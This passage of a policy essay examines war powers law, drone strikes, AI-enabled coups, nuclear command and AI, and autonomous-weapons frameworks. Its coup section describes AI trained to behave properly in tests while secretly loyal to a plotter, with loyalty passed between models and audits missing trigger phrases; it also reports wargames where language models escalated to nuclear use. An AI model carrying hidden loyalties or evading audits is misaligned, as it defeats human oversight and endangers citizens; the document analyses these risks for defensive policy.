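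The limit matters because it takes effect even if Congress does nothing. The 1973 law also let Congress order a withdrawal by a resolution that the president could not veto, but Just Security notes that this power has been widely viewed as unconstitutional since a Supreme Court ruling in another case. Opponents of a war must now pass a joint resolution and, if the president vetoes it, win two-thirds majorities in both houses to override the veto. The president therefore needs votes in Congress to continue an operation if it counts as hostilities, but otherwise opponents need far more votes to stop it.

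The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". Its Senate sponsor, Jacob Javits, said the word drew on "a whole body of experience and precedent". The House committee that worked on the law preferred "hostilities" to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader, and Just Security concludes that Congress meant to set a low threshold. But relying on precedent favours presidents, who create most of the precedents by acting first.

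### Libya in 2011

The United States and its allies began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May. By then NATO was leading the campaign. American forces mostly refuelled aircraft and supplied intelligence, but also carried out some strikes, some of them with Predator drones.

President Barack Obama neither stopped the Libya operation nor obtained congressional approval for it. On 15 June his administration told the House speaker in a letter that the operation did not amount to hostilities, citing the absence of sustained fighting, ground troops, and "U.S. casualties or a serious threat thereof". The Center for Constitutional Rights quotes the letter in *CCR Refutes Administration Claim of Authority to Continue Attacks on Lybia*. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that four limits together kept Libya below the threshold. Lawfare's summary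 and Koh's later written answers list these as limits on the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means used.

Savage (2011) reported in *2 Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*, a New York Times article, that the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with Koh and thought the Libya operation involved hostilities. Obama sided with Koh and the White House counsel.

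The administration also accepted that Libya was an "armed conflict", as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. This is awkward if Congress chose "hostilities" as the broader term. Koh answered that practice since 1973 mattered more than the dictionary definition. His argument has some merit, because Congress wrote the law with Vietnam in mind and wanted to keep American troops from being drawn into another such war. But Congress also wanted a say in whether the country attacks another one. If Libyan drones had bombed American air bases for two months, nobody in Washington would have denied that these were hostilities just because no Libyan was in danger.

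Lawfare reported that Obama did not dispute Congress's power to set a 60-day limit. This made the argument more useful to later presidents. A president who defines hostilities narrowly can ignore the deadline while professing to respect the law, without inviting the fight that would come from calling it unconstitutional.

### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. Trump notified Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period ended on 3 November. By then the military had carried out at least 13 more attacks and killed more than 60 people in total, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*.

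T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the Caribbean strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would not seek approval or an extension, the Daily Herald reported. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, a senior official argued that even on its broadest reading, the law concerned "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official said the strikes were "conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles" launched from ships too far away for the crews of the targeted boats to endanger any American.

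Koh treated low danger as one of four limits, but the 2025 argument relied mostly on it. The United States was acting alone, without the UN mandate it had in Libya, and the purpose of the operation was to kill people. The word "largely" also suggests that some strikes did not use drones. A crewed aircraft attacking a speedboat from high altitude is also very safe for its crew, so the argument would cover almost any attack on an enemy that cannot shoot back. Because shooting down a Reaper kills no American, drones extend the argument to enemies that can shoot back.

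The Justice Department made a related argument about the Constitution. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that the department's opinion mainly argued that the conflict fell below the level of a "war" that needs Congress's consent. To decide whether an operation is such a war, the department considers its expected size and length, and normally looks for significant risk to American personnel. It had applied the same test to Libya in 2011. Removing the personnel therefore strengthens a president's case for acting without Congress under both the Constitution and the 1973 law. The department had not published the boat-strike opinion when Just Security examined its separate opinion on the January 2026 attack on Venezuela.

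If a president sent 5,000 autonomous drones to bomb a small country for a year, from ships the country could not reach, then under the 2025 reasoning the 60-day period would never begin. Congress would have the least say when the enemy was weakest, even though an enemy's weakness does not make a war justified or wise. Congress could still refuse to fund the campaign, but that would take longer to have an effect if the military had already bought cheap drones.

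### A different argument over Iran

In the 2026 dispute over Iran, Trump told Congress on 1 May, around the deadline for it to approve the war, that hostilities had "terminated" because of a ceasefire, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). The administration does not appear to have argued that the risk to US forces was low, a claim that would have been hard to defend after Iran shot down a crewed F-15E in April.

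American strikes soon resumed, and in mid-July the administration formally notified Congress of new military action, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). Senators of both parties then questioned whether the administration was evading the law by starting another 60-day period, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026).

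| | Libya, 2011 | Alleged drug boats, 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the 60 days | 20 May | 3 November | About 1 May, then mid-September on the administration's count |
| Why the president did not need approval | The operation was too limited to be hostilities | Americans were too far away to be in danger | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |
| Part played by low risk to Americans | One of four reasons | The main reason | None apparent |

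*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) still saw no direct way to end the conflict on 24 November, even after the Democrats' large election victory that month. A determined president can therefore keep fighting past the deadline even when crews are in danger. Uncrewed forces did not create this problem, but the 2025 argument has an advantage over the one Trump used for Iran, because a drone campaign can stay safe for Americans indefinitely, while a ceasefire can collapse in public, as this one did.

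Congress could close this gap by defining hostilities to include any use of lethal force, however remote. The National Security Powers Act, a 2021 Senate bill, would have done so, but it never became law. A president could still ignore the deadline, and courts have generally avoided ruling on such disputes. But the definition would make it harder for the president's lawyers to justify continuing past the deadline, and the split among Obama's lawyers suggests that some would refuse to do so.

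### Do drones make voters more willing to fight?

Walsh and Schulzke tested this with mock news stories. Everyone in the main experiment read that al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the attack would be carried out by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They then rated their support for the attack on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again with 1,202 people recruited online.

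In the representative sample, people who read about paratroopers had 28 percent lower odds of giving the attack their fullest support than people who read about drones, after adjusting for age, party and other differences. If half the people who read about drones gave it their fullest support, about 42 percent of those who read about paratroopers would do so. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4 to 46 percent lower. The gap was somewhat larger in the online sample, where the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower.

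Drones and crewed aircraft received about the same support in both samples. Americans seem to regard all air attacks on militants as safe for their own side. This weakens the claim that removing the crew makes war more popular. The gain in support comes from avoiding ground combat, which air forces could do long before they had drones.

Another experiment asked 1,000 people to imagine being defense secretary and choose between pairs of attacks that varied in six ways, including the weapon, the objective and the likely harm to civilians. People again preferred drones to ground troops. But a high risk to civilians or a better chance of success changed their choices more than the weapon did. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip the balance only when opinion is closely divided.

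They also looked for signs that drones make people reckless. When a peaceful option was available, people wanted to try it first, whatever the weapon. Drones even made people stricter in one respect. Those who expected a weapon to be accurate were more upset by civilian deaths than those who expected it to be inaccurate, although both groups read about the same outcome. An uncrewed force might therefore reduce the political backlash leaders face over their own dead and increase the backlash over other countries' civilians. That would be welcome, provided that voters hear about those civilians.

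Even the modest effect on support may not be real, because people may infer something about the war from a government's decision to send drones, for example that the ground is too dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed this clue by telling people that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or troops. Across three experiments, support for the attack did not differ between drones and troops. Walsh was testing his own earlier result, which makes the correction more persuasive. However, *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue dissertation, found that people supported force more when it involved drones, because they saw less risk.

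These experiments measure how Americans react to a short story about starting an attack, mostly on terrorists. They cannot show how people feel in the third year of a war whose burdens they barely notice, the main subject of Singer's argument. They also used remotely piloted drones, and an autonomous force might worry people in ways that a piloted one does not. Above all, they provide little evidence about leaders. In 2025, the administration's lawyers could already cite the low risk as a reason not to ask Congress, without any change in public opinion.

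### When soldiers say no

Soldiers in most democracies must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and carried out the operation.

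A government can weaken this check without replacing soldiers with machines, as the boat strikes show. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the strikes are lawful and that personnel who take part are immune from prosecution, and a spokesperson told The Intercept (2025) that the military must follow lawful orders. Many experts and members of Congress call the same strikes illegal killings. A junior officer is in a poor position to overrule the department's lawyers, so refusal works best against orders that are unlawful under any interpretation, such as an order to arrest the opposition.

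### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. Plotters currently need many people to seize buildings, cut communications and keep the state running afterwards, and they need most of the remaining army to stand aside. Any of these people can refuse, desert or warn the press. If AI systems can do their jobs, a plotter no longer has to win them over.

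For a coup to work, the machines must obey the plotter instead of the law. A head of state could arrange this openly by ordering that military AI answer directly to the head of state and defending the change as faster or more secure. Nobody would have to break a law until the day of the coup, and by then the officers who might have objected could be gone.

A plotter without public office would need military AI that was secretly loyal to them. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave properly in every test but serve a particular person once it was running the army's robots. If the company used AI to build its later models, the loyalty might pass from one model to the next with few people able to notice. A government could buy such a system without knowing about the loyalty.

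A further danger is that a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to an AI model far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons, while their opponents had only weaker models. This might give them enough power to take over without first controlling the army.

Some of these steps are much closer than others. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could keep a hidden behaviour, triggered by a particular cue, through standard safety training. That is some way from a model that behaves normally for years and then helps its master at the right moment, but it shows that ordinary training may not remove a planted behaviour. Exclusive access already exists to a degree, since the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they release.

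Replacing soldiers is further off. Today's drones can destroy a government building, but they cannot search it, arrest the people inside or run a ministry, and they depend on technicians for fuel, repairs and ammunition. However, plotters seldom need a whole army. A few thousand machines that kept loyal regiments in their barracks might be enough, so the risk could arrive well before most soldiers are replaced.

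The plotter would also be dismissing the people who could restrain the machines, and would then have nobody to call on if the machines did something unintended. A cautious dictator might keep some soldiers for that reason alone.

### Would machines refuse?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to build AI that will not help with a coup. A military system built this way would refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. Researchers call this law-following AI. A machine has no family to threaten and no career to protect, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript.

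It is hard to decide whose view of the law the machine should follow. If a drone had treated the Justice Department's opinion as the law, it would have attacked every boat. If its makers had trained it on the opinions of the department's critics, it would have refused an order from an elected president on a question that no court had settled. A narrower rule avoids much of this problem. The machine would refuse to use force against the legislature, the courts, election officials or peaceful crowds at home, and would leave disputes over foreign wars to people.

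Even a narrow rule can fail if the commander controls the information the machine receives. A plotter could report that terrorists had taken over the parliament and order the drones to attack them. The machine would need a way to verify the report, such as confirmation from a court or from the parliament itself. It would also need protection against an enemy who forged messages from these bodies to make it refuse a lawful order.

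Divided authority has to cover software updates as well as commands, because anyone who can rewrite a system's rules on refusing orders can also delete them. One arrangement would require an official outside the military to agree before autonomous forces act inside the country, and a majority of a separate board to agree before anyone changes the refusal rules. These approvals would be far too slow for missile defence, but governments can usually wait an hour before using armed robots at home. Engineers could keep the refusal rules separate from the software that recognises targets, so that weekly updates to that software would not need the board's approval.

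Buying from several suppliers also helps. Human soldiers differ, so some will obey an outrageous order and others will refuse. A thousand drones running the same model will probably all obey or all refuse. If the drones ran three models from three companies, a plotter who had corrupted one model would still face drones running the other two.

Independent auditors could search for hidden loyalties by examining the training data, testing how the model treats orders from different people, and checking that the deployed model is the one they examined. This would deter a careless plotter but might miss a loyalty triggered only by a secret phrase. Auditors also offer little protection against a leader who can dismiss them, and the Pentagon's senior review has the same weakness.

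| Danger | Most useful safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that openly obey one leader | Refusal rules, with outside approval for use at home | The leader rewrites the rules or appoints the approvers |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits and several suppliers | Auditors miss the cue, or the suppliers share one underlying model |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Sharing access with the legislature, courts and other agencies | Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely |

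### Refusal and elected leaders

The main objection to these safeguards is that they move power from elected leaders to whoever writes the rules. President Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 so that nine Black students could attend a school that a court had ordered to admit them. A machine with a crude rule against using troops at home would have refused that order, which would have helped the governor who was keeping the students out. The dispute over company limits on military AI raised the same worry, but those limits are contract terms that a government can reject, whereas a machine's refusal in the middle of a crisis leaves no time to negotiate.

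A robot's refusal to carry out a lawful order is more serious if no one else can do the job. If the president can send soldiers instead, the order is delayed and the president has to convince them that it is right. If no soldiers are left, software can veto the order. This is a good reason to keep enough human troops for any operation at home, even after machines have become cheaper and better at it. Keeping them would also preserve the older check on leaders, which is that soldiers can refuse orders.

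Human armies are a poor standard for judging autonomous forces. By one common academic count, soldiers and other members of the elite have attempted nearly 500 coups since 1950, and about half succeeded. Many soldiers obeyed their colonels rather than the law. In a country where officers regularly overthrow governments, machines that would not take part in a coup could be an improvement. But in an established democracy, where coups are very rare, the machines would have to match the human army's good record.

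Obeying the law does not always protect democracy, either. In 1974, Portuguese officers broke the law to overthrow a dictatorship, and free elections followed a year later. Machines that followed the law would have defended the dictator. The safeguards therefore make most sense where the law already limits the leader, and they could make an existing tyranny harder to remove.

### Human control over the decision to fight

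Soldiers' refusal and a deadline for Congress both take effect after a leader has chosen war. In *Il/legal War*, Suchman (2025) argues that human control should begin earlier. Suchman supports the call for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons but thinks it leaves out how wars start. For Suchman, the relevant humans are all the people in whose name a government fights, and their control could include refusing to deploy a weapon at all if the war is illegal. The chapter appears in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025).

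Suchman's example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American memo asking for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on the war. Gun hoped that publicity would stop Britain from joining the invasion, but Britain joined despite huge protests around the world. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after the defence threatened to seek documents on whether the war was legal.

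The case supports Suchman's point that perfect control over each weapon would not have made the war lawful. It is less clear that more democracy would have prevented the war. Congress authorised the invasion in October 2002, the House of Commons approved it in March 2003, and Walsh and Schulzke note that more than 70 percent of Americans favoured it. But a vote is a weak form of control if the government decides what voters may learn. Suchman's best reply is that both governments relied on bad evidence about Iraqi weapons, so the public and its representatives did not know what they were approving.

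Suchman also calls for dismantling the structures that profit from war, a much larger political programme that does not follow from the Iraq case alone. The narrower demand for accountability would be easier to meet. Legislatures could insist on seeing the intelligence and legal opinions before they vote, and on publishing the opinions soon afterwards. That would have helped in 2025, when the Justice Department kept its reasoning on the boat strikes secret while the deadline passed.

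Gun's case also suggests that refusals by people other than soldiers matter. Gun learned of the memo because GCHQ needed human translators. AI can now do much of that work, and an agency that relied on it would have fewer employees who might read such a memo and decide the public ought to know.

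## Is AI kept out of the decision to use nuclear weapons?

No government has said that it lets a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people must keep control of that decision, but none has made a legally binding promise. In June 2026 a US Senate committee proposed a legal ban, but as of 9 December it was unclear whether the year's defence bill still contained it. Machines already do much of the work before and after the decision, and a leader with ten minutes to choose depends heavily on it.

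### Five stages of nuclear command

| Stage | What happens | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites see the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile | Detect the missile and predict where it will land | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Advice | Officers describe the threat and the possible responses | Store and calculate attack plans | Pick the options and explain them |
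| Decision | A national leader orders a nuclear strike or decides against one | Nothing, according to public statements | Decide |
| Transmission | A coded order goes to missile crews, submarines and bombers | Carry the message | Check the code and carry out the order |
| Delivery | The weapon travels to its target | Steer a missile all the way | Fly a bomber |

Automated delivery is as old as the long-range missile, which steers itself and can't be recalled after launch. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such a missile because a person has chosen the particular silo or base it will hit.

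AI is more likely to change warning and advice than the decision itself. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI would help leaders by sorting information faster but must never make the decision for them. A military can therefore keep AI out of the decision and still use it heavily for warning and advice.

### Perimeter and Poseidon

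The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. It went on duty in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described how it was meant to operate:

1. The leadership switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
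3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch.
5. The officers could then fire special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Perimeter thus automated much of the transmission stage and the part of the decision that determined who was allowed to make it. According to Yarynich, a person still had to act at the end. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but popular accounts often describe Perimeter as fully automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, though outsiders cannot check how it works today.

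Britain deals with the same problem by having each prime minister write sealed instructions for the commanders of its missile submarines, who open them if an attack has destroyed the government. Like the Soviet leaders who switched on Perimeter, the prime minister decides something in advance, but no machine controls whether a British commander can read the instructions, and the commander can think about what they say.

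Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin presented it in 2018 and announced a test under nuclear power in October 2025. It automates delivery, but nothing Russia has published suggests that it could launch without an order.

Poseidon is still harder to control than a missile because it is slow. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take about four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, while an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so its owner might be unable to call it back. If the two countries agreed a ceasefire after two days, Poseidon could still destroy a city two days later. Wood counts limits set beforehand as control, but they are a weak safeguard over a journey of several days.

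A ban on automated launch would cover a fully automatic Perimeter but not Poseidon. Negotiators who want to cover both would need a second rule, perhaps one requiring governments to be able to recall or disarm any nuclear weapon that takes days to reach its target.

### What governments have promised

| Statement | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, politically and "at all times" | National policy |
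| France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for decisions by the president | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |
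| US Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Law, if Congress passes it |

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision, as well as to carrying it out. "Informing" covers warning and advice, so sending a satellite alarm to the president without an officer assessing it would seem to break the promise. However, a later administration can replace the review at any time. Congress went a little further in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2025, which states as national policy that AI should not undermine the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. That policy is in statute, but it does not prohibit any particular system.

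France and Britain made their promise with the United States in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's own defence AI policy, published a few weeks earlier, expressly allows some use of AI in its strategic systems, as long as politicians keep control.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. This mattered mainly because China had not said so publicly before. They signed no agreement, and each government issued its own summary. The statement covers only the decision, so either country could fully automate its warning system and still comply. It also provides no way to verify compliance. Russia does not appear to have made an equally explicit promise.

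On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until all states have given up nuclear weapons. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained.

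Three governments that had promised human control thus voted against a demand for it. Two parts of the text may explain why. It applies to whole communications systems, while the three had promised control only of actions critical to the decision. It also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence are unlikely to endorse. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American complaint about "centralized control over a critical technology", but that complaint was about another resolution, on military AI in general.

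The vote shows that these governments want to write their own rules, but it is poor evidence that any of them wants a machine to launch its missiles. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not binding. RSIS still values it as a basis for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes it as a cautious step that rivalry between the major powers will limit.

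### The Senate committee's proposed ban

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the NDAA would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. This prohibition has no exception for human judgment, which makes it stricter than the draft's rule for conventional weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid conventional weapons to apply lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

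The word "detonation" in the draft could be useful for something like Poseidon. The draft would forbid software from choosing when such a craft exploded as it waited off a coast, even if a government argued that no machine had decided on the launch because a person had ordered the craft to sea. This would apply only to craft belonging to the United States.

In 2023, three Democrats and a Republican proposed a bill to deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The bill, quoted in techyes' *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*, also said that such a system must not "select or engage targets" for a launch. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to reserve the launch decision to the commander-in-chief, according to her office. The bill by Reed and Coons followed in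 June and would also have barred AI from "making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

The committee left out a limit on nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed on 2 June. The Arms Control Association describes it as a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), also lists selecting nuclear targets among the AI uses that need written approval from an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior. The Pentagon would have to test the system in realistic conditions, document how it might fail and normally tell Congress 15 days before using it.

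The committee does not seem to have explained the omission. One likely reason is that a targeting ban would be hard to write. Nuclear planners decide years in advance which bases and silos to threaten, which warhead to assign to each, and how to time the explosions so that one does not destroy the next incoming warhead. They have used computers for this since the 1960s. Congress would have to distinguish AI from the older software, and a broad ban might take away a tool that could find plans with fewer civilian deaths. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to use AI more, and a narrow ban on launch decisions would not take away anything the military says it wants.

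The omission still matters because a president who orders a strike generally picks from plans that others prepared. If software chose the targets in those plans, it would have made much of the decision before the crisis began. Roff saw this danger in machines that draw up target lists. Gillibrand's approval procedure would be a reasonable compromise, since it would let planners use AI but hold a named senior official responsible for its use.

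### Did the final bill keep the ban?

As of 9 December 2026 there was no public confirmation either way. The ban had support from both parties in the committee. Slotkin told NOTUS that a provision gets into the base text of the bill only if both sides agree (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). But the committee approved the bill as a whole by 18 votes to 9, and both Slotkin and Gillibrand voted no (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*, 2026). A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared a bill that the whole House had passed with one that only the Senate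 committee had approved.

The first two titles of the compromise bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December have no heading on nuclear launch. The clause would probably come much later, because most of the nuclear provisions in the Senate committee's version were from section 1511 onward.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to test how AI would behave if it could decide to use nuclear weapons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ran eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that used them most readily had not been through the usual safety training.

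Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer two-player games between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, truthfully or not, and then secretly chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or a misunderstood order, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

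| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents raised its choices to the top of the scale. In one of those cases, it had ordered strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

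After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training had taught the model restraint that weakened under pressure, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so other details may have contributed.

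### From the game to the command post

These results do not mean that AI advisers would cause a nuclear war in 95 percent of crises. Payne wrote the scenarios to be tense, some of them told a model that its chance might never return, and every game ended with a winner. A model that used a nuclear weapon lost nothing outside the game. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games, and these accidents could only make matters worse, whereas real crises also produce missed orders and broken equipment that slow things down.

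People did not play Payne's games for comparison. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a US-China crisis, but it used a different scenario and older models. People also use nuclear weapons more freely in games than in life. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with senior officials, the fighting grew into a nuclear catastrophe. The much higher rate of nuclear use in Payne's study than in Rivera's is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more dangerous, since Payne's games put the models in a nuclear crisis from the start.

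The simulations are more useful for finding faults that a buyer should test for. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in calm scenarios might conclude that it was almost too cautious, then consult it in a crisis with 12 minutes left, when it might be much less so. The absence of concessions is also worrying in an adviser. A president given a list of five options that never includes a face-saving retreat may not think of retreating, even if it is the best choice. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Advice is the realistic use, but none of these experiments measured how a human leader would respond to a model's recommendations.

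### Does the leader decide in name only?

Critics can argue that the promises protect very little. If machines detect the attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, a president who approves the recommendation a few minutes later may be exercising no more judgment than an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up.

Two false alarms show that officers do not always accept a computer's warning of an attack. On 9 November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly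 because ground radars had not confirmed it. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

Petrov had knowledge about war that the sensors did not provide, and arithmetic shows why it was so valuable. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 percent of alarms are real. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, about 91 percent are real. The screen looks the same in both cases, so someone has to judge how likely the enemy is to attack, and that judgment depends on politics as much as on sensors.

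People do not always make that judgement well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado as an enemy missile, and its crew shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide and little other information. Bode and colleagues found the same weakness in air defence generally.

The objection is therefore right about some command systems and wrong about others. A leader makes a real decision if there is time to ask questions, some of the evidence comes from sources that do not share the machine's faults, and it is feasible to wait. AI could allow more time for questions by analysing data faster. But it could make the evidence less independent if the same model interpreted the satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports, because one error might then look like three separate confirmations. Human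 advisers can also be wrong together, but a president can question them and notice when they hesitate.

How long a country can wait before deciding to retaliate depends more on its forces than on its software. A country whose missiles would be destroyed on the ground has to decide from warnings alone, before the first warhead lands, while a country with missile submarines safely at sea can wait until it knows whether an attack has happened. Yarynich defended Perimeter on similar grounds, arguing that Soviet leaders who were sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to launch on an alarm that might be false. On that view, a partly automated system gave people more time to decide, but they also had to trust that its sensors would never mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack.

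## Which international frameworks have been proposed, and do they reach the strategic level?

As of early December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November the parties to a UN weapons convention agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument" on them, and left open whether it would be binding. Several voluntary frameworks already exist. Some set higher standards for ministers and senior commanders than the draft instrument does, but governments can ignore them without breaking any law.

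| Framework | Legal force in December 2026 | What it asks above the level of the weapon's user |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons convention talks | None yet; the result may or may not become a binding protocol | Legal reviews, testing and a responsible chain of command, without naming an office |
| General Assembly resolutions | Recommendations | Nothing; they call for talks |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Voluntary | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of military AI |
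| REAIM summit documents | Voluntary | Clear chains of command and information about national oversight |
| Incidents agreement | A proposal by two researchers | Governments notify each other, mark their craft and keep out of agreed areas |

The general laws of war already apply to people quite high in the chain of command. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. It also places duties on people who plan or decide on an attack and makes commanders responsible for preventing their subordinates' violations. The United States and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined it.

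### The two-tier draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states can attach protocols on particular weapons, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of an instrument, under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

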